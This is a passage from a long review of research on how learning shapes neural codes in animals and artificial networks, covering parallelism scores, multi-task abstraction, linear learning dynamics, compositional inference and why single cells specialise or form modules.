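Only the term containing c and D shrinks as the number of examples grows. Suppose c²·D is 1 and no noise lies along the coding directions, so that 1/s is 0. With f = 1, the error is 12% after 10 examples and 4% after 100. With f = 0.5, it is 26% after 10 examples and still 25% after 100. More examples can therefore help a downstream neuron compensate for a weak signal, but not for overlap between the variables' codes.

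The theory also gives the best code for each amount of practice. If the underlying variables are independent, they should have orthogonal directions, and the variance of activity along the direction for variable i should be proportional to

ω_i / (2p·ω_i + π·Σω_k)

where ω_i is the variance of that variable. A variable with more variance matters more to the average task. For two variables with variances of 4 and 1, the best code after one example gives the larger variable about three times as much variance as the smaller. After 100 examples, the two are nearly equal. The participation ratio rises from 1.6 to 2.0. With little data, it is better to concentrate on what usually matters, and the less informative variables become worth representing later.

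The theory's prediction can be consistent with the monkey recordings, in which the code lost dimensions, because the prediction is about activity related to the task, while total dimensionality also includes everything else. For example, if two relevant directions have variances of 1 and 0.1, and four irrelevant ones have a variance of 1 each, the participation ratio is 5.2 overall and 1.2 for the relevant activity. If learning raises the variance of the weaker relevant direction to 1 and reduces that of each irrelevant one to 0.1, the overall ratio falls to 2.8 while the ratio for the relevant activity rises to 2.

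Wakhloo and colleagues found this combination in recordings from eight rats that learned to alternate between the arms of a W-shaped maze over eight sessions. They treated position and velocity as the underlying variables. During the first four sessions, the rats made fewer and fewer mistakes, and a linear readout of the variables improved. Total dimensionality fell in both the prefrontal cortex and CA1, but the dimensionality of the relevant activity rose. After that, performance levelled off, total dimensionality began to rise, and single neurons tracked the variables less strongly.

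The theory predicts the later changes for a good code but not the early ones, which the researchers attribute to a starting point far from any optimum. Artificial networks they trained on many tasks changed in similar ways early in training. The rat recordings were multi-unit, so they may misrepresent the dimensionality of the whole population.

In the monkeys' task, only one yes-or-no variable matters once both objects have appeared, so learning can do little except reduce the dimensionality of the relevant activity. In the corridor, by contrast, the mouse has to distinguish many stages that look the same. Sun and colleagues also measured the correlation between pairs of activity patterns rather than dimensionality, and this correlation can fall whether or not the total number of dimensions rises.

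Both sets of results fit the rule that learning makes neural codes more similar for situations that lead to the same expectation and less similar for situations that lead to different ones. In the monkeys, the codes for old and new colours with the same meaning converged, while the codes for the two contexts remained distinct. In the mice, the codes for identical grey walls diverged when different events were about to follow, but converged at the start of the corridor, where the two kinds of trial were equivalent.

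The rule has exceptions, because the hippocampus still distinguished old indicator patterns from new ones with the same meaning. It may keep more sensory detail than the prefrontal cortex. But brain area alone doesn't explain the difference between the monkeys and the mice, since the rats' prefrontal cortex and CA1 changed in similar ways, and the human hippocampus aligned its codes across rules.

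How an animal learns a task also affects whether it keeps representing features it doesn't need. Wójcik and colleagues point out that their monkeys were given the whole task at once and never needed the shapes' width. In many earlier experiments, animals learned tasks in pieces, or a feature that was irrelevant in one block became relevant in the next. Discarding such a feature would make the next block harder, which may be why the monkeys of Tafazoli and colleagues weakened their colour code rather than discarding it when they didn't need it.

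### Many tasks with one structure

El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, studied what mice learn from a long series of related tasks. In each task, a mouse had to visit four of the nine locations in a grid maze in a fixed order to collect water, then start again from the first. The locations changed between tasks, but the loop structure stayed the same. Nine of the thirteen mice completed 40 tasks.

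When a mouse first reaches the fourth location in a task, it has never travelled from there back to the first. In late tasks, mice took the shortest route back more often than they returned to the first location too early, from the second or third. This difference was not significant in early tasks. The mice had therefore learned the loop structure separately from any particular set of locations.

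Recordings from the medial frontal cortex of seven mice during tasks 21 to 40 showed that about 74% of the neurons tracked progress to the next goal. For example, a neuron might fire halfway to each reward, whether the journey took 5 seconds or 15. The neurons kept these preferences across tasks, even in loops with five locations.

The researchers didn't find neurons that represented the same stage, such as "the third stage of the loop", in every task. Many neurons preferred one of the four stages in a given task, but only 24% of these kept that preference in a new task, where chance is 25%. When the mice repeated the same task later in the day, 78% kept it.

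El-Gaby and colleagues explain this by proposing that each neuron is anchored to a particular event, such as reaching a reward at location 6, and fires a fixed number of stages after it. If location 6 is first in one task and third in another, the neuron's preferred stage moves by two. Neurons with the same anchor move together and form a module, which works as a memory of when that event last happened. For a new task, the mouse then only has to activate the existing modules in a different order.

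This is a form of composition, and the main evidence for it comes from predicting neurons' behaviour in tasks left out of the analysis. The anchor that fitted a neuron best in the other tasks correctly predicted its preferred stage 39% of the time, where chance was 25%. Between tasks, 29% of neuron pairs moved together. These effects are statistically very secure because they come from hundreds of neurons and thousands of pairs, but many neurons don't follow the scheme closely. Neurons' activity at the predicted moment also helped forecast whether the mouse would return to the anchor location, on average up to tens of seconds later, even after the researchers accounted for its choices on the previous ten trials.

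Neurons that were close together on a module's loop were also active together during sleep. This was equally true before and after the day's tasks, so the arrangement was in place before that day's tasks began. It could have formed during the first 20 tasks or existed before training. Results from two mice favour a role for learning. After 40 tasks with four-location loops, the mice switched to five-location loops, and their neurons took on delays of more than four stages.

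El-Gaby and colleagues trained no artificial networks on these tasks. They stress that they didn't test higher-level composition, such as joining half of one known sequence to half of another. Harris (2025), in *Neural maps of world and behaviour in frontal-entorhinal circuits*, looked for the missing stage neurons in the entorhinal cortex, which is closely connected with the hippocampus, but early analyses found none there either. The medial part kept a stable map of the maze across tasks, and the lateral part tracked progress to the goal.

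### Which individuals and cells the studies follow

A population's code can change because neurons change what they respond to, or because some fall silent while others become active. An experiment has to follow the same cells over time to distinguish these, and the studies differ in how far they do so.

| Study | Individuals | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Wójcik and colleagues | Same two monkeys from the first session | New sample in every session |
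| Sun and colleagues | Same 11 mice from novice to expert | About 3,950 per mouse tracked across sessions |
| Wakhloo and colleagues | Same eight rats over eight sessions | Population measures calculated for each session |
| El-Gaby and colleagues | Same mice over up to 40 tasks | Tracked across up to six late tasks in two days |

Only the recordings from mice in the virtual corridor followed individual cells from the beginning of learning to the end, and in those mice the code changed in both ways at once. The monkey recordings did not follow individual cells throughout learning, so a neuron that responded to the combination of colour and shape in the fifth week may have responded to colour alone in the first week, or to nothing in the task.

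## Theory of how shared directions form during training

During learning, the code for a variable sometimes becomes the same across contexts. Wójcik and colleagues found this in monkeys, and Courellis, Minxha and colleagues found it in people. It is hard to tell from recordings which feature of the task or the brain was responsible, but researchers can calculate the cause in a simple enough artificial network.

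### Several tasks at once

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, studied feedforward networks, in which activity passes from input to output without feedback. They described each item by five continuous variables and deliberately started the networks with a code for these variables that generalized poorly. Only about 4% of units responded to any one item, and the participation ratio was close to 200. A linear decoder could read the variables from this sparse activity, but a decoder trained on one half of the items did much worse on the other half.

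The researchers then trained a network to perform several yes-or-no tasks at once from this input. Each task had its own random flat boundary through the space of the five variables, and the network had to report which side an item was on. The researchers examined the last layer before the output.

When the network learned one task, activity in that layer collapsed onto a line, which was enough for that task but of little use for others. The code began to generalize once there were more tasks than variables. With eight tasks, a decoder trained on half of the items classified the other half with over 90% accuracy, even for classifications the network had never learned. With nine tasks, a linear regression fitted to half of the items explained over 80% of the variance in the variables' values for the other half, although the network had been trained only on yes-or-no answers.

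Johnston and Fusi explain shared directions by the dimensionality of the correct answers. If the output is a weighted sum of the layer's activity, the layer must represent the answers linearly for the network to perform well. Ten answers that all depend on the same five variables lie close to a five-dimensional subspace. Training strengthens the component of the activity that represents the answers until it dominates. The dimensionality of this component is about the number of tasks or the number of variables, whichever is smaller. This approximation improves as the number of variables grows, and the networks did develop less parallel codes when there were few variables.

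Networks trained only on tasks without this common structure didn't develop a shared code. The researchers made these tasks by dividing the space into compartments and assigning each one to "yes" or "no" at random. The answers to two such tasks barely correlate, so there is no small subspace for training to strengthen. But when a network also learned 15 flat-boundary tasks, its code still carried over strongly, even with more than 45 compartment tasks. The tasks that use the variables consistently can be a minority because they all strengthen the same few directions, while each of the others adds its own small distortion.

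*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) reports the same effect in recurrent networks, where the shared code is a two-dimensional sheet of stable states, a flat analogue of the ring attractors that Driscoll and colleagues found.

### The best solution is parallel

Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025), in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, replaced the approximate argument with a proof for a simpler case, which they revised in March 2026. A network with one hidden layer has to report several yes-or-no variables, such as shape and colour. Training minimises

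Σ (y − ŷ)² + λ₁·‖W₁‖² + λ₂·‖W₂‖²

where y is the correct output, ŷ is the network's output, W₁ and W₂ are the weights into and out of the hidden layer, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the penalties on large weights. In the main case, the input patterns for different items are all at right angles, so the input's parallelism score (the cosine between a variable's coding directions in two contexts) is 0.

This function isn't convex in the weights, so it may have several separate minima, which makes it hard to minimise. Wang and colleagues instead described the hidden layer by the distribution of its units' response patterns across items. The function is convex in that distribution, so any minimum is the best possible. They found that every optimal solution places the items at the corners of a cube-like shape with one axis per variable, which gives a parallelism score of exactly 1. This result requires small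 penalties and at least two hidden units per variable.

In the toy system with two cells, adding the conjunction cell would require extra weights without helping the network output either variable, so the solution with the lowest penalty leaves it out. As in the networks that Wójcik and colleagues trained, removing the unneeded part takes a penalty as well as the task.

The proof extends to many activation functions if the layer is wide enough, but only to inputs in which the directions that matter for the output are at least as strong as the others. For deeper networks, Wang and colleagues could show only that the parallel solution is better than all nearby ones. The proof describes the solution that training would ideally reach, but not how the code develops or what it looks like if training stops early.

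### Two variables, two modes

Yang and colleagues calculated the whole course of training by simplifying the network further. Its units are linear, so they pass on weighted sums unchanged, and there are only two variables, the shape s and colour c of the toy system. Any input that depends on them is a sum of four terms:

x = x₀ + s·x_S + c·x_C + s·c·x_SC

The signal mode x_S is the effect of shape common to both colours. The interaction mode x_SC corresponds to the conjunction cell and makes the direction for shape depend on colour. As before, ν is the interaction strength divided by the signal strength, so for the inputs ν_x = ‖x_SC‖²/‖x_S‖².

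The correct outputs, or targets, have the same kind of ratio, ν_y. It is 0 if the network only has to report shape and colour separately, and above 0 if it also has to report the exclusive-or grouping.

Let λ_S and λ_SC be the strengths of the two modes in the hidden layer. The earlier formula for the parallelism score, (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), then becomes α = (λ_S − λ_SC)/(λ_S + λ_SC). Under Yang and colleagues' assumptions, each mode grows independently of the others:

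dλ/dt = 2γ·a·b·λ/(1 + γλ)²

Here a and b are the strengths of that mode in the inputs and the targets, and a larger γ means a weaker penalty on the output weights. The equations for the two modes combine into one for the score:

dα/dt = (1 − α²)·a_S·m_S·(1 − ν_x·ν_m)

The remaining pull of the targets on the signal mode is m_S = γ·b_S/(1 + γλ_S)². It weakens as λ_S grows, because the network already predicts most of the shape component and has less error left to correct. The ratio of the pull on the interaction to the pull on the signal is ν_m = ν_y·[(1 + γλ_S)/(1 + γλ_SC)]². The score rises when ν_x·ν_m is below 1 and falls when it is above 1.

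Suppose that ν_x·ν_y is less than 1. While both modes are weak, they grow exponentially, and the signal grows faster. As the pull on the signal fades, the interaction partly catches up. Late in training each mode grows in proportion to √(a·b·t), where t is the training time, so λ_SC/λ_S settles at √(ν_x·ν_y). The final score is therefore

α = (1 − √(ν_x·ν_y))/(1 + √(ν_x·ν_y))

With ν_x = 0.25 and ν_y = 0.16, the square root of their product is 0.2 and the final score is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67, which is between the inputs' score of 0.60 and the targets' score of 0.72. With ν_y = 0, the final score is 1 for any inputs with a finite ν_x, consistent with the proof by Wang and colleagues. When the only rule is exclusive-or, as in the experiment by Wójcik and colleagues, the targets have no shape component, so ν_y is infinite and the score approaches −1.

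The law does not require penalising only the output weights, as Yang and colleagues did. The function that Wang and colleagues minimised penalises both sets of weights, and for a linear network with small penalties its minimum has the same ratio, √(ν_x·ν_y).

### Why the score can rise and then fall

Yang and colleagues prove that if ν_x·ν_y is between 0 and 1 and the score starts below its final value, the score rises past that value to a single peak, then falls back towards it. The height of the peak depends on the size of the initial weights. The table applies their exact solution to the example with ν_x = 0.25 and ν_y = 0.16, for a hidden layer whose score starts at 0.60, the same as the inputs' score.

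| Initial strength of the signal mode (γλ_S) | Highest score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9997 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

At the peak in the top row, the network has removed about 80% of the penalised error due to shape, but less than 0.1% of the penalised error due to the interaction. It has learned what holds for shape in general but not the exceptions for particular colours, so a nearly perfect score can be a sign of incomplete learning.

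This state can also last a long time. In the same row, the score is still above 0.9 after eleven times as much training as it took to reach the peak. The plateau is longer with smaller initial weights, growing with the logarithm of 1 divided by the initial strength. Anyone who measured the score during the plateau could easily mistake that value for the final one.

Yang and colleagues looked for these effects in ordinary nonlinear networks trained on images of red and blue cubes and spheres. In a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters across an image, the score rose, fell, and then levelled off well below 1. In another set of image networks, the highest score was lower when the initial weights were larger.

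### Depth and nonlinearity

Adding hidden layers gives the targets more influence. With L hidden layers, the ratio λ_SC/λ_S in the last hidden layer ends at ν_x^(1/(L+1))·ν_y^(L/(L+1)), which is the square root above when L = 1. In the example, four hidden layers raise the final score from 0.67 to 0.70, and more layers cannot raise it above the targets' 0.72. Depth makes the code more parallel only if the interaction is weaker in the targets than in the inputs. The score also changes gradually from layer to layer within one network. In the image networks, scores were also higher in deeper networks and in later layers.

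Yang and colleagues studied nonlinear units in very wide networks with one hidden layer. They compared the parallelism score of the units' summed inputs with the score after the activation function. They proved that applying erf (an S-shaped function similar to tanh) or ReLU (which replaces negative sums with zero) never raises a positive score and generally lowers it.

A ReLU can lower the score substantially. If each unit's summed input is a random mixture of shape and colour, equally strong on average and with no interaction, the score is 1 before the ReLU and 1/(π − 1), or about 0.47, after it. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, which bends the flat arrangement of the four items and so introduces an interaction between shape and colour.

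The best ReLU networks of Wang and colleagues still have a score of exactly 1 because each hidden unit depends on only one variable and its summed input is never negative for the training items, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. Yang and colleagues assume that summed inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution across units, which rules out this kind of specialisation. The weakening therefore occurs in mixed populations, not in all populations of nonlinear units.

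The activation function also affects the solution that training reaches. Erf networks approximately follow the linear law if their units stay in the nearly straight part of the curve and the penalty is weak. In ReLU networks, the inputs matter more and the targets less. Even with ν_y = 0, the score of the summed inputs reaches 1 only if ν_x is at most 1, and it approaches −1 as ν_x grows. Yang and colleagues derived this result for shape and colour signals of equal strength. The limit on ν_x matches the condition in the proof by Wang and colleagues, which requires the relevant input directions to be at least as strong as the others, although the two groups used different methods.

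### Checks in large models and in monkeys

If activation functions make codes less parallel, removing one should make the codes more parallel. Yang and colleagues tested this in two open transformer models: DINOv3, which processes images, and Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model from Google. They replaced the activation function in one transformer block at a time with a function that returns its input unchanged, or with the nearest equivalent.

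In DINOv3, they did this in each of the 24 blocks, and the score for shape on the cubes and spheres rose or stayed the same every time. In Gemma 4, they changed only the last block and studied 18 language pairs, such as English and Spanish, with 80 word pairs for each. The score was the average cosine between the differences for separate word pairs, such as "water" minus "agua" and "bread" minus "pan". It rose for all 18 language pairs, from 0.207 to 0.242 on average. A decoder trained on half of the word pairs to tell the two languages apart improved from 94.4% to 95.3% on the other half, though it got slightly worse for French and Spanish.

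These changes go in the predicted direction, but those in Gemma 4 are small. Replacing the activation function also changes the size of the block's output, and so its weight in the model's running total, which could itself alter the score. A control that rescaled the output without removing the nonlinearity would help separate the effect of output size from that of the nonlinearity.

Yang and colleagues applied the result about depth to the brain. They reanalysed public recordings from two macaques in V4, an intermediate visual area, and in the inferior temporal cortex, a later one. Boats, tables, fruits and animals differ in whether they are natural and whether they have limbs, so the direction from boats to tables can be compared with the direction from fruits to animals. With 88 recording sites from each area, the parallelism score was about 0.68 higher in the inferior temporal cortex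 for both variables. A decoder for limbs trained on one pair of categories was right on the other pair 60% of the time in the inferior temporal cortex and 37% of the time in V4. A decoder for naturalness was right 66% and 39% of the time, respectively. Accuracy below 50% suggests that the coding direction in V4 partly reversed from one pair to the other.

The difference between the areas is large, but it only weakly tests a theory about learning, because the animals were already familiar with the visual world. Any account in which later visual areas respond more to categories and less to appearance would also predict the same order. The data include only four categories, and 70 of the 88 sites in V4 came from one monkey.

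### When learned facts can be combined

Yang and colleagues' networks see every combination of shape and colour during training. Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, studied conclusions that never appear in training and can only follow from facts that do. In these linear networks, each item has a learned position and each relation is a learned displacement. The network learns that item a stands in relation r to item b by reducing the squared length of

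(position of a) + (displacement of r) − (position of b).

The network uses the same displacement for every fact about a relation, so the shared direction is built in, but the network has to learn how the displacements combine. For example, if step x followed by step y always leads to the same place as a single step z, the network can infer new facts about z by learning that the displacement of z is the sum of the displacements of x and y.

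Whether a network can learn this rule depends on its training facts. Each fact is a linear equation, and if the equations leave the sum undetermined, further training on the same facts won't determine it. Rydel created this situation by training networks on z-facts that never joined the two ends of a known path of x and y. Adding one fact that did so was enough to determine the rule. After 2,000 more passes through the training facts, the simplest networks answered 77% of untrained questions about z correctly, and networks with two or three layers of weights answered all of them correctly. Identical networks without the extra fact answered between 3% and 11% correctly.

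Even when the facts determine a rule, a network takes time to learn it. In the simplest networks, the error in the rule is a sum of parts that shrink exponentially, each at a rate set by how strongly the facts constrain it. When networks learned 16 such rules with different amounts of support, the median time for a rule to become usable ranged from 4,000 to about 21,000 passes. With three layers of weights, the range narrowed to 1,125 to 1,400 passes. When given the same initial weights as the networks, the theory predicted these times with a median error of zero at the resolution of the measurements.

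A single new fact can also make many conclusions available at once. Rydel trained networks on two sets of items that used the same relations but had no facts in common, then added one fact linking the sets. The networks were like someone with accurate maps of two islands who doesn't know where one island lies relative to the other, and who needs only one measurement between them to work out every other distance. Before the linking fact, networks correctly answered about one or fewer of 80 questions across the two sets. Afterwards they eventually answered between 78 and 80, depending on depth. The median time to reach 72 correct answers was 24,082 passes in the simplest networks and 2,250 in the deepest. While one set of items was moving into place, 468 of the 600 linked networks temporarily got at least one old fact wrong, and all but one recovered.

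Many inferences can suddenly improve without the network gaining a new ability, because they may all have depended on one fact it had not yet learned. Rydel tested only relations that combine by addition, in linear networks, so we don't yet know whether the timing would follow the same equations for other relations or in nonlinear networks.

### What it would take to test the law in a brain

Yang and colleagues' law depends on several assumptions that may not hold for recordings from animals. It assumes linear units, but neurons are not linear, and if they behave more like ReLU units, the final score should depend mainly on the inputs and much less on the task. The derivation also assumes that all combinations of the variables are equally common, but in everyday experience they are not. Ripe strawberries, for example, are nearly always red. Finally, it assumes that the four components of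 the input are at right angles to one another, which is not true of the slanted toy code, whose shape and colour directions are 60 degrees apart.

The model also keeps the output weights at their best values for the current hidden activity throughout training. For this to hold in a brain, the connections leaving an area would have to adapt much faster than those entering it. Yang and colleagues compared this model with ordinary training, in which both sets of weights learn at the same rate. The scores from the two methods differed early in training but were close later. The model's prediction of the final score is therefore safer than its prediction of an early peak, although the image networks, which were trained in the ordinary way, also had a peak.

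Brains may not learn by gradient descent. *Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge* cites several biologically plausible ways to approximate gradient descent, but adds that its effect on the codes in neural circuits is not yet precisely understood. An adult animal also starts a new task with connections shaped by earlier learning rather than small random ones.

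To test the law, an experiment would have to measure ν_x, control ν_y and follow α over time. Recordings from the area that supplies the input would give its parallelism score α_x, from which ν_x = (1 − α_x)/(1 + α_x). The task could control ν_y. For example, an animal could see a coloured shape and then receive a cue to report its shape, its colour or its exclusive-or group. Activity before the cue would have to support all three reports, and making the exclusive-or report rarer would lower ν_y. If ν_x were 0.25, groups of animals with ν_y of 0, 0.16 and 0.64 should end with parallelism scores of 1, 0.67 and 0.43.

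The recordings would have to follow the same neurons from before training until long after performance had levelled off, because a score near 1 might reflect the temporary plateau. They would also need enough trials to correct for noise, which lowers the score by lengthening the measured arrows without making them more parallel. Without this correction, a code that only became less noisy with practice would seem to become more parallel. None of the learning experiments described earlier measured ν_x and ν_y alongside the score.

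If the groups' final scores were in the predicted order but differed from the predicted values, the linear equation would be wrong, though the task would still be influencing the code. If the scores followed ν_x and hardly differed between tasks, the ReLU version of the theory would fit better.

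## Why single cells specialise: energy, wiring and sparsity

Rotating population activity does not change its parallelism score, so a network with a score of 1 may have some cells for shape and others for colour, or it may spread both variables over every cell. Explaining why cells specialise therefore requires a cause that distinguishes the axes of activity space, which correspond to single cells, from other directions.

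*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) describes several possible reasons why single cells specialise. No cell's firing rate can fall below zero, so rotating a possible code can produce an impossible one. Connections take up space and use energy, so it also matters which cells are close together. A penalty on total squared activity doesn't explain specialisation by itself, because this total is the squared distance from zero activity, which rotations preserve.

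### Energy and the range of joint values

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out when an energy cost and the limit at zero together produce specialised cells. Their simplest network converts a set of variables s into activity z, from which it must recover the variables exactly:

z = W_in·s + b_in, s = W_out·z + b_out, z ≥ 0

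Of all the codes that meet these conditions, they look for the one that minimises

⟨‖z‖²⟩ + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²)

The first term is the average squared activity, which stands for the energy used in firing, and the second is a penalty on the connections.

The toy system with shape s and colour c shows how this works for two variables. In the separate code, the cells have activities s + b and c + b. Rotating this code by 45 degrees gives the mixed code, with activities (s + c)/√2 + b and (s − c)/√2 + b. The baseline b keeps a cell's activity from going negative, and the smallest baseline that does so uses the least energy. Connections use the same energy in both codes, so the codes differ only in the energy their activity uses.

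If s and c are zero on average, a cell's average squared activity is the variance of its signal plus b². A rotation doesn't change the total variance, so the code whose squared baselines have the smaller sum uses less energy. Separate cells have the smaller sum when, for example, s and c are each +1 or −1 and all four pairs occur. Each separate cell then needs a baseline of 1, and the two squares add up to 2. A mixed cell's signal falls as low as −√2, for example when s and c are both −1, so each mixed cell needs a baseline of √2 and the squares add up to 4.

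Now suppose that the two variables never take extreme values together. The only pairs are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The separate cells still need baselines of 1, but the mixed cells' signals never fall below −1/√2, so their squared baselines add up to only 1. Mixed cells are now cheaper. Adding the variances gives the total activity costs:

| Pairs that occur | Correlation between s and c | Cost of separate cells | Cost of mixed cells |
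|---|---|---|---|
| All four extreme pairs, equally often | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| All four extreme pairs, with s = c 95% of the time | 0.9 | 4 | 6 |
| No extreme pairs | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The second row shows why variables don't have to be statistically independent for separate cells to be favoured. The variables are strongly correlated, but the baseline has to cover the worst case, however rarely it occurs. Independence favours separate cells only because it guarantees that every combination of values can occur. Dorrell and colleagues call this weaker property range independence, meaning that knowing one variable doesn't narrow the range of values the other can take. An earlier proof covered only fully independent variables.

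For two uncorrelated variables that run from −1 to 1, each pair of values that occurs can be plotted as a point. Separate cells are optimal exactly when a rubber band stretched around these points encloses the circle of radius 1 around the centre. If the band cuts into the circle, the best code has at least some mixed cells. When every pair occurs, the points fill a square whose corners are 1.41 from the centre, so a small cut at one corner changes nothing, but a cut that comes within 1 of the centre makes mixing worthwhile. Correlation turns the circle into a tilted ellipse, which still fits inside the square. In one test, removing a single data point changed the best code from separate to mixed. The condition doesn't depend on λ, which sets how heavily connections are penalised relative to activity.

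The code is extremely sensitive to single points because the network is required to recover the variables exactly. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed errors, the best code ignored very improbable combinations. A brain probably tolerates some errors too, so it is an open question how often a combination has to occur before it affects the code.

Dorrell and colleagues tested the idea in nonlinear networks that the proof doesn't cover. In one task, a network saw an image with a single lit pixel and reported which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions within that region. With ReLU units and penalties on activity and weights, units specialised in one of the two variables, but without these constraints they did not. Removing region-position combinations at the corners of the nine-by-nine grid made units mix the variables much more than removing the diagonal did, or correlating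 the variables while keeping every combination. The same pattern appeared in a network that compressed realistic images. Non-negative activity and an activity penalty may also partly explain why the softplus networks trained on many tasks formed clearer clusters than the tanh networks.

The idea extends to variables that change over time. Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks to produce two oscillations at once. If one frequency is a whole multiple of the other, certain combinations of values never occur, and the best code mixes the two signals. The best code separates them when the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, because the signals then eventually come close to every combination. A ratio such as 3 to 2 leaves gaps, but they are too small at the corners to make mixing worthwhile.

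### Two recordings of grid cells near rewards

Range independence may explain why two experiments published in 2019 found conflicting results about grid cells in the entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell fires at multiple locations as an animal moves around, and these locations form a regular triangular pattern. Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated this pattern but that the cells still represented only position. Boccara and colleagues found that the pattern warped towards the rewards, so the cells represented a mixture of position and reward.

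Position and reward were correlated in both experiments, so a theory based on statistical independence can't explain the difference. However, Butler and colleagues alternated between fixed reward locations and foraging for randomly placed rewards, so any position could occur with any reward location. Boccara and colleagues kept the possible reward locations fixed for a whole day, which ruled out many combinations of position and reward location.

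Dorrell and colleagues simulated this difference with linear recurrent networks that had to output their own position and their displacement from a reward. They varied the proportion of rooms in which the reward could be in only two places. The cells were mixed when this proportion was 100% and specialised at every lower proportion.

The theory fits a puzzling pair of results well, but it was proposed after the experiments, which also differed in other ways. Its prediction also depends on which experiences count towards the range. Boccara and colleagues' animals might have found food in other places on other days, and if the relevant range for the entorhinal cortex included those days, the theory would predict separate cells. A direct test would be to record the same grid cells while gradually adding random reward locations and see whether the warping disappears.

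The theory also suggests how researchers could mistake specialised cells for mixed ones. In another simulation, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated but range-independent, and each cell represented only one object. When the researchers analysed the cells as if they knew about only two of the objects, cells for the third seemed to respond to a mixture of the other two. The same error could affect surveys such as Posani and colleagues', which covered only eight variables. But Dorrell and colleagues don't think it accounts for all mixed selectivity. Updating the grid code as an animal moves, for example, seems to require neurons tuned to both position and velocity.

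### Networks that learn fastest with mixed units

Preventing negative activity doesn't by itself lead to specialisation. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) studied ReLU networks with no penalty on activity or weights. The inputs identified an object and one of three contexts. The network had to report some of the object's properties in every context and others only in a particular context.

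A ReLU unit is either silent or linear, so for any one input the network is equivalent to a linear network of its active units. Jarvis and colleagues used this to group the units by when they are active, then calculated how each group learns. They found one group that was active in every context and three groups that were each active in two contexts, but no unit that was active in only one.

The groups still produce the correct output because their errors cancel. Suppose an output should be 1 in context A and 0 in contexts B and C. The common group contributes the average, 1/3, in every context. The group active in A and B contributes 1/3, as does the group active in A and C, while the group active in B and C contributes −2/3. The total is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1 in context A, and 1/3 + 1/3 − 2/3 = 0 in each of the others.

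Networks develop this arrangement because it learns quickly. A group learns faster when its inputs are more strongly correlated with the required outputs over the examples for which it is active. Jarvis and colleagues showed that, of the arrangements available to a network with one hidden layer and three contexts, the one with groups active in two contexts reduces the error fastest. With four or five contexts, the groups were active in all contexts but one, so units became less specialised as the number of contexts grew. When a second hidden layer was added to the three-context network, every context shared the first layer, and groups in the second were again active in two contexts.

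The example also shows a limit of double dissociation. Silencing the group for A and B would impair both contexts but leave C intact, while silencing the group for B and C would impair both but leave A intact. Contexts A and C would show a double dissociation even though no unit is dedicated to either. To show that cells are dedicated to a function, researchers have to test how silencing them affects every other function.

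Energy use and learning speed can also predict the same result. In another task, Jarvis and colleagues gave networks an exclusive-or problem with a third input that separated the two answers by an adjustable distance 2Δ. Networks used the third input when Δ was large. When Δ fell below about 0.82, they switched to separate units for each of the four items, even though they could still have solved the task with the third input. Jarvis and colleagues explain the switch by learning speed, with the network adopting whichever solution it learns faster. Whittington and Dorrell show that comparing how much energy the two solutions use predicts the same switch. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to change how fast a solution can be learned without changing how much energy it uses.

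### Structural modules and functional modules

Pressure to save energy can make cells specialise without affecting where they are or which other cells they connect to. A network is structurally modular if its units form groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. Functional modularity concerns what the groups do, and double dissociation tests for it. A brain scan that maps connections can reveal only structural modularity, so it matters whether structural modularity implies functional modularity.

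Much of the interest in structural modules began with simulated evolution. Kashtan and Alon reported in 2005 that networks can evolve modules if their goals keep changing but share the same subgoals. In 2013, Clune and colleagues evolved modules by penalising connections. More recent studies apply similar penalties while a network learns.

The best-known example is the work of Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *AI system self-organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms* (2023) describes it as a very simplified model of the brain under physical constraints. Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, give the details of this type of network in a follow-up study. They assigned 100 recurrent units to positions in a box measuring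 5 by 5 by 4, and trained the networks to minimise

L = L_task + γ·Σ|W·D·C|

For each pair of units, W is the connection's weight, D is the distance between them and C is their communicability. Communicability counts all the routes through the network from one unit to the other, counting longer routes less. If two connections have the same weight and communicability, one between opposite corners of the box adds 6.4 times as much to the penalty as one between neighbours. In the control networks, the penalty was Σ|W|, which discourages connections regardless of location.

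The networks were shown a goal in one corner of a three-by-three grid, had to remember it through a delay, and then had to choose which of two options was closer to it. Sheeran and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with each penalty, gradually increasing γ, and analysed those with accuracy above 90%. Both types became more modular during training, but the spatial networks did so to a greater extent. Their connections were also concentrated in fewer strong weights, and longer connections tended to be weaker. Spiking networks, which communicate in brief pulses as neurons do, showed the same difference in modularity when they learned to recognise spoken digits.

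The spatial penalty therefore changes the wiring in two quite different tasks. But Sheeran and colleagues measure modularity using only the connections, so their measure can't show that the groups do different jobs. They also list mixed selectivity among the brain-like features that earlier spatial networks developed, so modular wiring and mixed responses in single units can occur together.

Physical layout may help explain activity on a larger scale as well. In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, only spatially embedded networks predicted activity in human brain scans. The network's regions had to have their actual positions in the brain, as a general tendency for nearby regions to behave alike was not enough. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance in wiring alone, though it doesn't test what each region contributes to the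 task.

### When separate modules do the same work

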